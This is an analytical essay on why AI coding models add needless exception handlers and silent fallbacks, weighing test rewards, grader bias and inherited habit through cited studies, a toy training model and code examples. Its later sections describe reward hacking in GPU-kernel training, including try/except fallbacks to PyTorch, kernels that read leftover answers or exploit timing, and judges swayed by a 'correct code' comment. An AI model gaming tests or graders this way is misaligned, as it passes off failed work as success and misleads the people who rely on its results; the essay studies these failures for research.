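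*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can be more selective. It describes models that could reason in two ways, trained on different mixtures of two kinds of problem. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that used one way of reasoning closely matched the share of problems it suited, so the models had learned when to use each. If training on code worked like this, models would add fallbacks only where they raised the reward. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested were much less selective, taking similar precautions against a failure whether or not it had been ruled out. But a model can learn to leave out needless fallbacks only if they lower its reward, which they don't when the reward depends only on passing tests.

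### A toy model of two styles

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model writes every program in either a defensive or a plain style, and that training can change only how often it chooses each. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The calculation uses these symbols:

- `q0` is the share of defensive programs before reinforcement learning, and `q` is the share afterwards.
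- `p_D` and `p_N` are the pass rates of defensive and plain programs.
- `c` is the amount of reward that a defensive program loses for its extra code.
- `β` is the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Many training methods include such a penalty so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities as it learns to get more reward. The penalty is `β` times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training then seeks the highest average reward minus the penalty. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution, in which each option's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/`β`).

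For two styles, the average reward is `q(p_D − c) + (1 − q)p_N`. Training should raise `q` until the gain in reward from raising it further equals the added penalty, which happens when

`p_D − p_N − c = β × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(q0 / (1 − q0))]`

Dividing by `β` and taking exponentials gives the odds of the defensive style, meaning its share divided by the share of the plain style:

`q / (1 − q) = q0 / (1 − q0) × exp((p_D − p_N − c) / β)`

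Suppose 30% of programs are defensive at the start, and defensive programs pass at a rate of 0.43 while plain ones pass at 0.40. A fallback would produce this gap of 0.03 if it turned 30% of attempts on one task in ten from failures into passes and made no difference elsewhere. If `β` is 0.01 and extra code carries no penalty, the odds that a program is defensive are multiplied by exp(0.03/0.01) = exp(3), or about 20. They rise from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to 8.6, which means 90% of programs are defensive.

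| Cost `c` of extra code | Odds multiplied by | Final share of defensive programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

An advantage of three percentage points is thus enough to make the defensive style dominant, and subtracting 0.05 from its reward nearly eliminates it. The drift penalty matters just as much. With no deduction for extra code and `β` at 0.1, the defensive share rises only to 37%, but with `β` at 0.001 it exceeds 99.9%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments. At 0.001 the model moved entirely to one format, while at 0.01 some answers still used another.

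The biggest simplification is that training can change only the choice of style, when it also changes which programs the model writes within each style. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) applies the same formula to whole answers. If a passing program scores 1 and a failing one 0, a `β` of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a passing program relative to a failing one by exp(100). Failing programs almost disappear from both styles, and the odds of the defensive style grow only by the ratio of the original pass rates, 0.43/0.40. Its share rises from 30% to about 32%, far short of 90%.

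Real training probably falls somewhere between these two results. A model can't identify in advance which programs will pass. It learns habits from thousands of tasks, and wrapping code in a handler is an easy one to learn. But as training improves the code itself, handlers turn fewer failures into passes.

A penalty on defensive code has an even stronger effect when the formula applies to whole programs. A penalty of 0.05 reduces the defensive share to about 0.3%, and a penalty of 0.001 more than cancels the advantage in pass rates. The toy model is therefore stronger evidence that penalizing clutter would reduce it than that tests alone make it take over.

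Some developers also train without a drift penalty, and neither the Laguna nor the KAT-Coder report includes one in its training formula. Without one, any advantage for the defensive style in the two-style model, however small, would push its share towards 100% if training went on long enough. The share it reached would depend on the length of training and the size of each step.

Finally, the formula uses exact average pass rates, whereas training estimates them from a limited number of attempts. Distinguishing a pass rate of 0.43 from one of 0.40 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,200 attempts in each style. A small run could fail to reinforce the better style, or could reinforce one that was merely lucky. In faul_sname's thread, the user 1a3orn suggests that this kind of accident produced the odd words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and compares it to an athlete who keeps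 eating the same breakfast sandwich because he ate it before two excellent games in a row. Luck alone wouldn't explain why models from different companies acquired the same habit, since it should make some of them less defensive.

### What the view predicts

If rewards for passing tests cause defensive bloat, the same model should write more of it after reinforcement learning than before. The increase should be largest for handlers and fallbacks that can rescue a failing program, and larger when training uses loose tests or unreliable environments than when its tests often require code to raise exceptions. Comparing models by skill is a poor substitute for comparing one model before and after, because a model may be more skilled as a result of better pretraining. Luo and colleagues found unnecessary precautions of all kinds in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the agent, and agents that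 performed better didn't reliably take fewer. For the same reason, this result doesn't show how reinforcement learning changed any model's style.

If this view is right, bloat should also grow more when a crash scores worse than a wrong answer. Jing and colleagues trained one version of their model with graded scores for failures and one without, on the same tasks. Counting the catch-all handlers in each version's programs would test this directly. The version trained with graded scores should write more of them, especially on tasks the model couldn't solve.

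Bloat should also shrink when it lowers the model's reward, even if the tests stay the same. This doesn't require an explicit penalty. In faul_sname's thread, Bronson Schoen points out that models in training never have to maintain the code they wrote, and expects their code to become very clean once they have to work on it for longer. A handler that hid a bug on the first task would then reduce the reward on a later one. faul_sname expects a fix even sooner, because language models can already catch much of this clutter when they review code, and a developer could use their reviews as part of the reward.

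## The view that graders and raters prefer code that looks careful

Comments never run, so a reward for passing tests can't favor them directly, but many models write them. The rival explanation, which starts from this fact, is that models write for a reviewer. People and other models also score code during training. These graders don't have to maintain the code and may not even run it, and they can see a comment, a check or an exception handler as a sign of care.

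Several users in the frontpage thread took this view. One compared needless checks to security theatre and summed up the behaviour as "Coding for the reviewer, not the user." Another replied that models learn "form over function", which leads to wordy comments, unwanted readme files and emojis. A third claimed that the people who do the reinforcing regard defensive code as correct. None of them offered evidence from a training run.

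The Qwen and KAT-Coder teams used judge models in training. Neither team's report mentions a reward for handlers or comments, but a judge model can favor them without being instructed to. A coding model might also add them because it expects a grader to prefer them, a possibility that researchers have tested by changing models' beliefs about their graders.

### Why models write so many comments

Raters may like comments. The clearest sign is in *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a preference-training dataset of answers rated by GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 rated the readability of programs for a search algorithm, it praised one for comments that explained every critical stage. It called another clear but faulted its comments as minimal. A model trained on such ratings would learn to comment more.

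GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer judges don't consistently favor explanation. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges gave explanation and clarity more weight than human developers did when rating chat answers, but gave explicitness and clarity less weight than developers did when rating code completions.

Human raters don't agree on comments either. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 software experts rate pairs of working Python programs, including 765 pairs that differed in how heavily they were commented. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale. For the pairs that differed in commenting, two experts' ratings of the same pair were 1.93 points apart on average, a larger gap than for complexity, modularity or readability. For one short function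 that computes Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the sparse one. Training on preference data could therefore increase or reduce commenting, depending on whom a company hires as raters and what it asks them to look for. That would fit the gap in commenting that Kraishan found between Claude Code and Codex.

Comments may also help the model itself, because it reads them as it writes the code below them. A reward for passing tests could then favor comments, which would weaken the best argument for the reviewer view. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming-contest problems. Strong models wrote comments outlining a solution, and these were placed at the start of a weaker model's answer. When the strong model's own solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's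 pass rate by 17 percentage points on average. Making one step of the outline wrong removed the gain, and comments written for a different problem lowered the pass rate by 21 points.

Those comments came from a better model. To find out whether models benefit from their own comments, Pan and colleagues told 14 models to write none. Four did significantly worse, including Gemma 4 E4B, which fell from 54% to 39%, and GPT-5.4 Nano, which fell from 60% to 46%. The other ten showed no significant change. If a model like Gemma also needs its comments during training, commenting would give it a far larger advantage on tests than the three points that made the defensive style dominant in the two-style calculation.

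Even comments that only describe the code can affect a model's performance. When Pan and colleagues asked models to describe every block or non-trivial line, two gained about 5 points and three lost between 4 and 13. But good models can do without comments. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved about 81% of the problems, although comments made up 0.1% of the first model's output and 71% of the second's. A model that reasons at length before writing the program can work out its plan in that reasoning. A comment such as "Return the result" contains no plan, so the need for working notes is a poor explanation for such comments.

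### How training lengthens answers

The remaining explanation is that training makes all output longer, including comments. In an October 2026 review, Kadam names two mechanisms that could contribute to verbose code, one in preference training and one in reinforcement learning from tests. Kadam points out that the original studies didn't examine code quality.

In the original study for preference training, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations with an assistant. Training made the answers longer in all three sets. On general questions, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

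Singhal and colleagues compared the reward of answers of similar length before and after training to see how much of the improvement was due to length. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained for general questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

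`reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|`

An answer of the target length scores 1, and one that is 20% too short or too long scores 0.8. On general questions, models trained only on this score beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for models trained on the learned reward. In conversations the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may favor long answers. But when Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each general question and submitted the longest, that answer won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. The training must have improved the answers in other ways too.

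Singhal and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the reward models. Raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores for general questions correlated with length at 0.72. If the same happens with comments, a mild preference for them among raters could become a strong incentive to write them. Length mattered least for the technical questions, which are the closest of the three to programming, though Singhal and colleagues suggest that this was partly because those answers were already near the length limit.

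The other mechanism is in GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that it divides each attempt's score by its length. When half the programs in a group pass, GRPO spreads +1 over the tokens of each passing program and −1 over those of each failing one:

| | Each token of a 200-token program | Each token of a 400-token program |
|---|---|---|
| Program passes | +0.005 | +0.0025 |
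| Program fails | −0.005 | −0.0025 |

Needless code lengthens a program, which slightly weakens the reinforcement per token if the program passes and weakens the penalty per token if it fails. Training therefore favors shorter programs among those that pass and longer ones among those that fail. If this mechanism contributes to defensive bloat, it should do so mostly on tasks that the model usually fails.

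Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by answer length. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected version limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, also divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

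Later work confirms the pattern but disagrees about its size. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that a small model trained with GRPO gave longer wrong answers than right ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) attributes much of the effect to training on wrong answers, since a similar method produced shorter output when it learned only from right ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), however, right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step of GRPO, so the bias has little effect. In GSPO, a related method, right answers dominate and output tends to shrink.

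Length here means the length of the whole answer, including any reasoning before the program, so training might lengthen the reasoning without lengthening the code. Kadam knows of no study that measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. A general push towards length also doesn't explain why the extra lines are so often guards and handlers, since longer variable names or more helper functions would add length just as well.

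### How judges respond to extra comments and code

Researchers can test the reviewer view directly by giving graders the same program with and without the features that make it look careful. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) came closest to this test in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed all the comments. Six models then judged whether each solution was correct.

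Adding the comment "correct code" at the top of faulty programs made model judges less likely to recognize them as faulty. GPT-4o recognized 63% of the faulty Python programs without the comment and 51% with it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share fell from 84% to 58%. Asking a judge to write test cases before deciding reduced the comment's effect but didn't eliminate it.

Moon and colleagues also added functions that the program never calls, which, like checks for things that can't happen, serve no purpose. Adding one function had no consistent effect across the judges. With eight added, Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized 47% of the faulty Python programs, down from 64%, and accepted 89% of the correct ones, up from 80%. These additions made the programs more than five times as long, a much larger increase than a few error handlers would cause.

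Ordinary comments can also distract a grader from errors. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) describes models trained to choose the better of two programs. They were 6–10% less accurate at picking the correct program when the code included comments, perhaps because good-looking comments made faulty code more attractive. These models had been trained on code without comments, so the unfamiliar input could also explain the drop, but models trained on code with comments did worse overall too.

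Judges can be swayed even by a description of the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code unchanged and added short notes about the two candidates to the judge's instructions. When a note said that one candidate had rich formatting and engaging trivia, a GPT judge's accuracy at choosing between generated unit tests fell from 77% to 63%. The notes weren't part of the code, though, so a coding model couldn't earn reward this way by adding a handler.

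Comments can also reassure people without helping them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether a statement about a function's result was correct. Comments explaining the statement didn't make them more accurate, but incomplete comments made them more confident than no comments did.

None of these experiments added an exception handler to an otherwise identical program. They are therefore good evidence that careful-looking comments can make a grader favor a program, weaker evidence that useless code can, and evidence only by analogy that exception handlers can.

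### Code written for a security scanner

A grader can also be a program that reads code without running it. Security scanners, for example, search for patterns that often cause vulnerabilities. One user in the frontpage thread remarked that avoiding a false alarm from such a tool sometimes requires security theatre.

In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of Python programs, one insecure and one secure, to train smaller models to prefer the secure version. Two security scanners found problems in 37% of the supposedly secure programs, so the researchers had GPT-4o revise the code using the scanners' findings. One round of revision reduced the share with problems to 12.7%, and three rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the extra rounds also left the code over-engineered.

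Training on the over-engineered examples gave slightly worse results. After training on data from one round of revision, the model StarCoder2 solved 38.9% of a set of coding problems, and scanners found flaws in 11.4% of its programs on a security test. With data from three rounds, it solved 36.5%, and scanners found flaws in 12.2%.

When the researchers read their preference-trained models' errors, they found that some models had added try/except blocks and wrapper functions to try to make the code secure. They don't say how many, and these models had learned from data revised only once. Still, this is a rare case in which a preference for careful code is known to have come before the extra handlers. The researchers also tried training without the part of the method that preserves general coding ability. StarCoder2's share of flawed programs fell to 8.0%, but it solved only 27.4% of the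 coding problems. Models trained this way tended to write incoherent code or code that Python couldn't parse, which a scanner can mistake for secure code.

Code that scores better on a scanner doesn't necessarily score better with other graders. Kadam tested a method that repeatedly sends a scanner's findings back to the model for correction. Compared with the simpler approach of generating several programs and keeping the best, the method did better only on the scanner's count of problems, and a model judge rated its code lower for every model tested.

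### Would a reviewer accept a silent fallback?

This view explains silent fallbacks less well than it explains comments. A reviewer who thinks about `except Exception: return 0` will see that it can hide a bug. One user in the frontpage thread constantly found such code in Claude's work and kept having to remind Claude to fail fast. The developers in Luo and colleagues' study were also much less willing to accept work with unnecessary precautions. If graders in training judged code as these developers did, training would discourage silent fallbacks and other unnecessary precautions.

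The usual reply is that many graders don't look that closely. The price function that returned 0 after a failed query looks careful on its own, and the harm appears only in the page that calls it. A judge that accepts a faulty program because of a two-word comment is unlikely to check that page.

A rater who runs the program may still miss the fallback, because the page loads and looks finished. The rater then acts like a loose test, so the reviewer view predicts the same fallbacks as the view that blames tests.

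But inattention explains only why a grader fails to penalize a fallback. Training makes fallbacks more common only if graders prefer them at least slightly, either because the handler looks careful or because the program seems to work. Giving graders a rubric of what to look for could reverse that preference. Without one, the view explains what a hurried reader notices, such as comments and visible checks, better than it explains a substitute value buried deep in the program.

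## The view that defensive code is a reasonable default

Many of the handlers and checks that annoyed Karpathy in nanochat would be good practice in another program. According to the second alternative to the test-reward explanation, models add them because they often can't see enough of a program to know which precautions it needs, and because they learned from human code full of handlers. Many users also ask for robust code, and some programs have to keep running when something breaks.

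### What the model can't see

Suppose a model has to write a function that formats a customer's name. The programmer may know that the rest of the program never passes it an empty value, but the model may not. If the model wrongly assumes the name is never empty, the function crashes, so adding one line to check for that seems worthwhile. An agent can check the other files, but some guarantees aren't in any file, such as an agreement that another team always fills in the name.

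If missing information were the main cause, agents should stop taking precautions once the project shows that a failure is impossible. Luo and colleagues found that precautions then fell only from 39% of runs to 30%. In one of their tasks, the agent had to switch to a method that exists only in Python 3.10 and later. One version of the project supported nothing older, so checking for the method was pointless. In the other version, a note said that a tool built for Python 3.8 used a copy of the same code, which made the check reasonable.

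Agents responded much better to facts in the user's request than to facts in a project's files. In 50 pairs of tasks, one version of the request stated a limit, such as that the user needed only one run of one test file, and the other didn't. Agents did more than the limit allowed in 26% of runs when the request stated it, and in 79% when it didn't. Agents may therefore overlook facts in a project's files, although the two sets of tasks also involved different kinds of precaution. But two experts had confirmed that an agent would come across each fact in the files while doing the task, so some agents probably saw the fact and took the precaution anyway.

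Uncertainty about whether a value can be missing is also a poor reason for a silent fallback. The model can instead add a check that raises an exception. The check adds a line or two of code and exposes the mistake if the value is ever missing. A fallback requires more information than a check, because the substitute value has to be right.

Shore recommends checks of this kind where one part of a program meets another, but only if the program wouldn't fail promptly without them. A function that stores a value for later needs to check that it isn't missing, because the crash would otherwise happen far from the mistake. The check is unnecessary if the function uses the value immediately, since a missing value will usually crash it right then.

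### Inherited habits and explicit requests

Programmers wrote needless handlers long before language models did. In 2004, Shore called it common to return a default when a setting is missing. In *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, de Pádua and Shang (2017) analysed 16 open-source projects containing 11,797 handlers. In the median project, 32% of handlers caught a generic type such as `Exception`, and 28% were written for exceptions that the code they guarded couldn't raise. The 28% figure may be too high, because the analysis relied partly on documentation to identify possible exceptions.

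The median share of generic handlers was 74% in the C# projects and 18% in the Java ones. Java's compiler forces programmers to deal with certain exceptions, and Java editors suggest the specific type to catch. Empty handlers were rare overall.

A model could learn to write catch-alls and useless handlers from such code without any reinforcement learning. But simple imitation should produce them about as often as humans do, and Parris found more suppressed exceptions in AI-written files than in human ones. Imitation could still explain the excess if models copy habits from one kind of program into another, such as adding a handler that suits a web server to a short script.

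Some evidence also suggests that models can write less protective code than humans. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three families of models wrote from the functions' descriptions. The models' versions had roughly half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity, a measure that rises with each extra branch in the code. The comparison favors shorter code from the models, because a human function may handle cases that its description doesn't mention. The models included DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are older than the agents that prompted most of the complaints. Even so, training on human code evidently doesn't make every model over-defensive.

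Some users ask for defensive code in the files of standing instructions that many projects keep for coding agents. For *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 such files for the Cursor editor and classified the contents of 65 rule files by hand. Testing and error handling made up 6% of the instructions they identified. Users wanted guard clauses (checks that leave a function early if something is wrong), proper exception handling, clear error messages and logs. Some wanted the agent to validate all input.

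These requests explain some of the extra code, but following most of them would make failures easier to see. An agent that replaces an error with 0 isn't following an instruction to handle errors properly. Redundant checks also conflict with the instructions in some of the files to write clean, simple code.

### Programs that have to keep running

Defensive programming is an old discipline with good arguments behind it. According to an article published by ACCU, a programmers' association, a little paranoia at the start makes code more robust in the long run. The simple assumptions behind a program get lost as it grows, and disks fill up, networks fail and computers crash whatever the programmer does.

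Duffy (2014) argues the opposite in *If you're going to fail, do it fast*. Duffy attributes about 90% of the exceptions in Microsoft's .NET platform to conditions that should stop a program at once, such as a number outside its permitted range. These are usually programming errors, and Duffy thinks code very rarely has a legitimate way to handle them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a full disk, unlike a misspelt name, isn't a programming error.

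Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems that store or process data across many machines and have to survive faults. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic: all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error it could have survived and then handled it wrongly.

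| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Handler caught too much and shut the system down | 8% |
| Handler was unfinished, with a "TODO" comment | 2% |
| Other faulty handling that any test of the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| More complex faults in error handling | 34% |
| Not caused by faulty error handling | 8% |

In one case, the database HBase was splitting a large section of a table in two. It removed the record of the old section, but an exception stopped it from creating the new ones. The handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by making the handler try again.

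In another case, developers of the file system HDFS wanted a machine to shut down if it was running the wrong version of the software. Their handler caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the central server shut down every machine that stored data. A plain fail-fast rule would have done no better, because the machines should have kept running.

These failures show why error handling needs care, but they are a poor argument for adding handlers by default. All but one of them happened even though the developers had checked for the error. The largest group of trivial mistakes was also the kind that users complain about in AI-written code. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests seldom run the handlers that agents add, so mistakes that a simple test would expose could easily go unnoticed in those handlers too.

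However, the 92% doesn't show that handlers do more harm than good. Yuan and colleagues point out that an error a handler deals with correctly never becomes a failure, so it couldn't enter their sample. Faulty handling contributed to only 25% of the less serious failures, which they take as a sign that handlers mostly kept errors from bringing down the whole service.

### A test for a justified handler

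These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any handler:

1. Can the error happen here?
2. Does this code know what to do about it?
3. Will someone learn of it?

If any answer is no, the code is usually better without the handler. Anthropic's rule that Claude should validate only at system boundaries is a shortcut for answering the first question.

Most functions rarely or never raise exceptions. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examines the test suites of 25 Python systems, which ran 5,372 functions. Only 21% of these functions ever raised an exception, and the median function in that group raised one in about a tenth of its calls. The share may be higher in real use, where networks and disks fail in ways that tests seldom reproduce.

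**A payment request.** A shop's request to a payment company crosses a network, so sometimes no reply will come. The shop then can't tell whether the customer has paid:

```python
try:
    provider.charge(order.total, key=order.id)
    order.status = "paid"
except TimeoutError:
    logging.exception("No reply for order %s", order.id)
    order.status = "payment unconfirmed"
```

This handler passes the test. The error is likely, and the new status, which both the customer and the staff can see, is true whether or not the payment went through. A status of "failed" could lead the customer to pay twice, while "paid" could lead the shop to send goods that haven't been paid for. The `key` lets the payment company recognise a repeated request, so the shop can safely repeat the request later.

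**A dictionary key that always exists.** A Python dictionary stores values under names called keys. This one is fixed in the program:

```python
LABELS = {"paid": "Paid", "open": "Awaiting payment"}
label = LABELS.get("paid", "Unknown")
```

`get` returns "Unknown" if the key is missing, but the line above defines that key, so the fallback fails on the first question. The plain lookup, `LABELS["paid"]`, is shorter and gives better protection against future changes. If someone renamed the key next year, the plain lookup would raise a `KeyError` identifying the missing key, while the version with the fallback would show customers the word "Unknown".

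Suppose a research prototype averages measurements from 500 files, one of which is damaged. The error can clearly happen, but the script has no way to determine the right response. Skipping the file may bias the average, and counting it as zero certainly could. If the researcher is there to see the script crash, they can decide what to do in a minute. If the script runs overnight, skipping the file makes more sense, as long as the script lists the skipped files next to the result.

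### Do models guard against likely failures?

Well-judged defences in AI-written code would cover the failures most likely to cause trouble. KatanaLarp (2026), a pseudonymous programmer, tested something close to this in Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote code for ten situations that commonly cause failures in live services, then reviewed their own code in the same session. Across more than 3,000 trials, they caught the critical failure about 13% of the time. When KatanaLarp asked directly about the circumstances that cause it, the models identified the failure every time.

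One task was to write code that repeats a request when an outside service, such as a payment company, doesn't answer. The models' code caught connection errors and waited one second before the second attempt and two before the third. But every copy of the program waited the same amount of time, so thousands could retry at once and overwhelm a service that was just recovering. Adding a random amount to each wait fixes this in one line. Depending on the model, the reviews found the problem in 4% to 63% of trials.

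The code also repeats a request after a timeout without checking whether the first one went through. For a payment, this could charge the customer twice unless the payment company recognises repeats. KatanaLarp doesn't discuss this flaw, which the `key` in the payment example prevents.

Another task was a scheduler, a program that runs jobs at set times. Without being asked, the models added a lock to stop two threads (parts of one running program) from changing the task list at the same time. Busy services often run a second copy of the program on another machine, where the lock has no effect. Both copies would run every job, so customers could receive each email twice. Four of the five models never caught this problem in review, and the fifth caught it 8% of the time.

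This is weak evidence against the view that models' precautions are well judged. The experiment is one author's work and had no human reviewers for comparison. Direct questions such as "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?" also gave much of the answer away by indicating where to look, and KatanaLarp concedes that anyone would expect a gap. The experiment included no harmless code, so a model that finds a problem whenever someone hints at one would also have scored 100%.

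The 13% also covers only failures that depend on how and where the code runs. The models were fairly reliable at catching faults in the code itself, including missing error handling. A defender could say that the models again lacked information, since nobody had told them there would be two copies or 1,000 clients. Still, the results fit a pattern in which models guard against what they can see in the code and overlook what is likely to happen around it.

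DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes worse judgment where a handler was clearly needed. The Columbia University researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools. One was a journal with a button that asks an AI service to summarize the day's entry. In one example, the agent had made up an access key, so the request failed and the user saw the ready-made text "Today was a good day…" instead of a summary. In another, the code caught the error and logged it where an ordinary user would never look, while the page showed "Generating…" forever. Requests to outside services do fail, so both handlers pass the first question, but neither told the user that anything had gone wrong. DAPLab doesn't report how often this happened.

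Asking models about every possible failure also has a drawback. Lawson, in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, finds that agents reviewing a complex program will report about as many bugs as they are asked for. An agent told to keep reviewing and fixing tends to add one patch per bug until the code is tangled. Each patch may guard against a real failure, but Lawson argues that someone has to weigh the extra lines against the chance that the failure will occur. Agents are bad at finding a simpler design that would make many patches unnecessary.

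### Whether the style is bad and where it came from

Whether defensive code is bad and whether reinforcement learning caused it are largely independent questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. Reinforcement learning can teach a useful habit, such as handling an empty list that the hidden tests include, and imitation can teach a harmful one, such as the catch-alls in human C# code. Showing that a handler is sensible or harmful therefore doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning caused it.

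Missing information could justify a check, regardless of how the model learned to write it. Imitating programmers explains where a habit came from but doesn't justify it, since programmers make the same mistakes.

Imitation doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause either. It could easily account for the starting share of defensive programs in the two-style calculation, and rewards could then raise or lower that share. Developers can judge whether a handler is worth keeping by reading the code around it, but they can't tell from the code how much of the model's defensive habit predates reinforcement learning.

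## What training runs and experiments show about the cause

Researchers can tell the three views apart only by following a model's style through training, or by changing one thing and seeing whether the style changes. Few have done this for error handling. The clearest example of a reward that encouraged fallbacks comes from the narrow field of training models to write code for graphics processors (GPUs).

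### A fallback that passed the tests

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, often to do the arithmetic inside an AI model. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips. For each task, the model received a working program that used PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, and had to write a faster replacement in CUDA. The grader ran both programs on random inputs. A replacement with the wrong output scored 0, and a correct one scored

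`0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the new kernel's running time)`

A correct kernel that ran twice as fast as PyTorch therefore scored 2.3, and one that ran half as fast scored 0.8.

In early runs with small models, Baronio and colleagues often saw reward hacking. Some programs simply called PyTorch, and others inherited the original program's code under a new name. Still others wrapped a faulty kernel in a try/except that fell back to PyTorch. Here is a simplified version for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

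```python
def forward(x):
    try:
        return my_cuda_relu(x)
    except Exception:
        print("Custom kernel failed, using PyTorch instead")
        return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)
```

If `my_cuda_relu` doesn't compile, the handler catches the error and falls back to PyTorch. The output is correct and the program runs at about PyTorch's speed, so it scores about 1.3, which is more than a working custom kernel gets at half that speed. The printed failure message doesn't affect the score. The trick works only if the kernel raises an exception, since a kernel that runs and returns wrong numbers still scores 0.

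Baronio and colleagues think these hacks spread because the small models could rarely write a correct kernel, so the hacked programs were probably the only ones with a positive reward. GRPO then reinforces them very strongly. If 15 of 16 attempts at a task fail and one scores 1.3 through a fallback, GRPO rescales the fallback program's reward to about +3.9, almost four times what each success gets when half the attempts succeed.

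The team switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, and scored any program 0 if it contained certain terms, including `try`, `except` and `torch.nn`, which the fallback above needs. On some tasks, QwQ-32B still left the most compute-heavy operations to PyTorch and rewrote only the easy ones, so the team tightened the checks again.

In *Kevin-32B*, a blog post about the same project, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) also describe giving small models partial credit for code that compiled or ran. They found that this could distract a model from writing correct, fast kernels. According to the paper, some models started producing kernels that compiled but didn't give the right answer. This supports the idea that graded scores for failures can teach a model to avoid crashes without solving the task, although neither the post nor the paper connects this result to exception handlers.

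In the GPU runs, a handler and a fallback turned a failure into a high score, a real case of the kind that had been the most important evidence missing for the test-reward view. But Baronio and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether the models also added more handlers to other kinds of code.

### Shortcuts without exception handlers

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that supplied Kevin's training tasks, lists four common hacks, and the try/except fallback isn't among them. In two of the hacks, the program calls a ready-made library and either contains no kernel or never uses the one it contains. In a third, the program does nothing, and the test reads the right answer that the original program left in memory. The fourth exploits mistakes in how the test measures time.

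The lab made many tasks larger to make their timings more meaningful, and added more varied random inputs. It also published a way to spot impossible speeds. For example, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in a common 16-bit format takes at least 0.138 milliseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, so a kernel that appears to finish sooner can't be doing the full multiplication.

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton, a higher-level language than CUDA. They describe shortcuts such as hard-coded answers and dummy kernels that copy data while PyTorch does the real calculation. They rewarded a program only if it passed both its tests and a separate check for shortcuts, which combined fixed rules with a judge model.

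Their results show how much the tests alone can overstate a model's ability. The table gives the share of tasks for which at least one of ten programs passed:

| Model | Single operations, tests only | Single operations, with shortcut check | Combined operations, tests only | Combined operations, with shortcut check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before kernel training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
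| Same model after supervised fine-tuning | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning with the check | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| AutoTriton, another team's model | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |

Qwen3-8B already relied entirely on shortcuts for combined operations before it had any training on kernels, so reinforcement learning on kernels didn't create the problem. The training didn't make the problem worse either, since the gap between the two measures stayed at 54 percentage points on combined operations and fell from 6 to 3 on single ones. The training used only single operations, which may be why shortcuts remained so common on combined ones.

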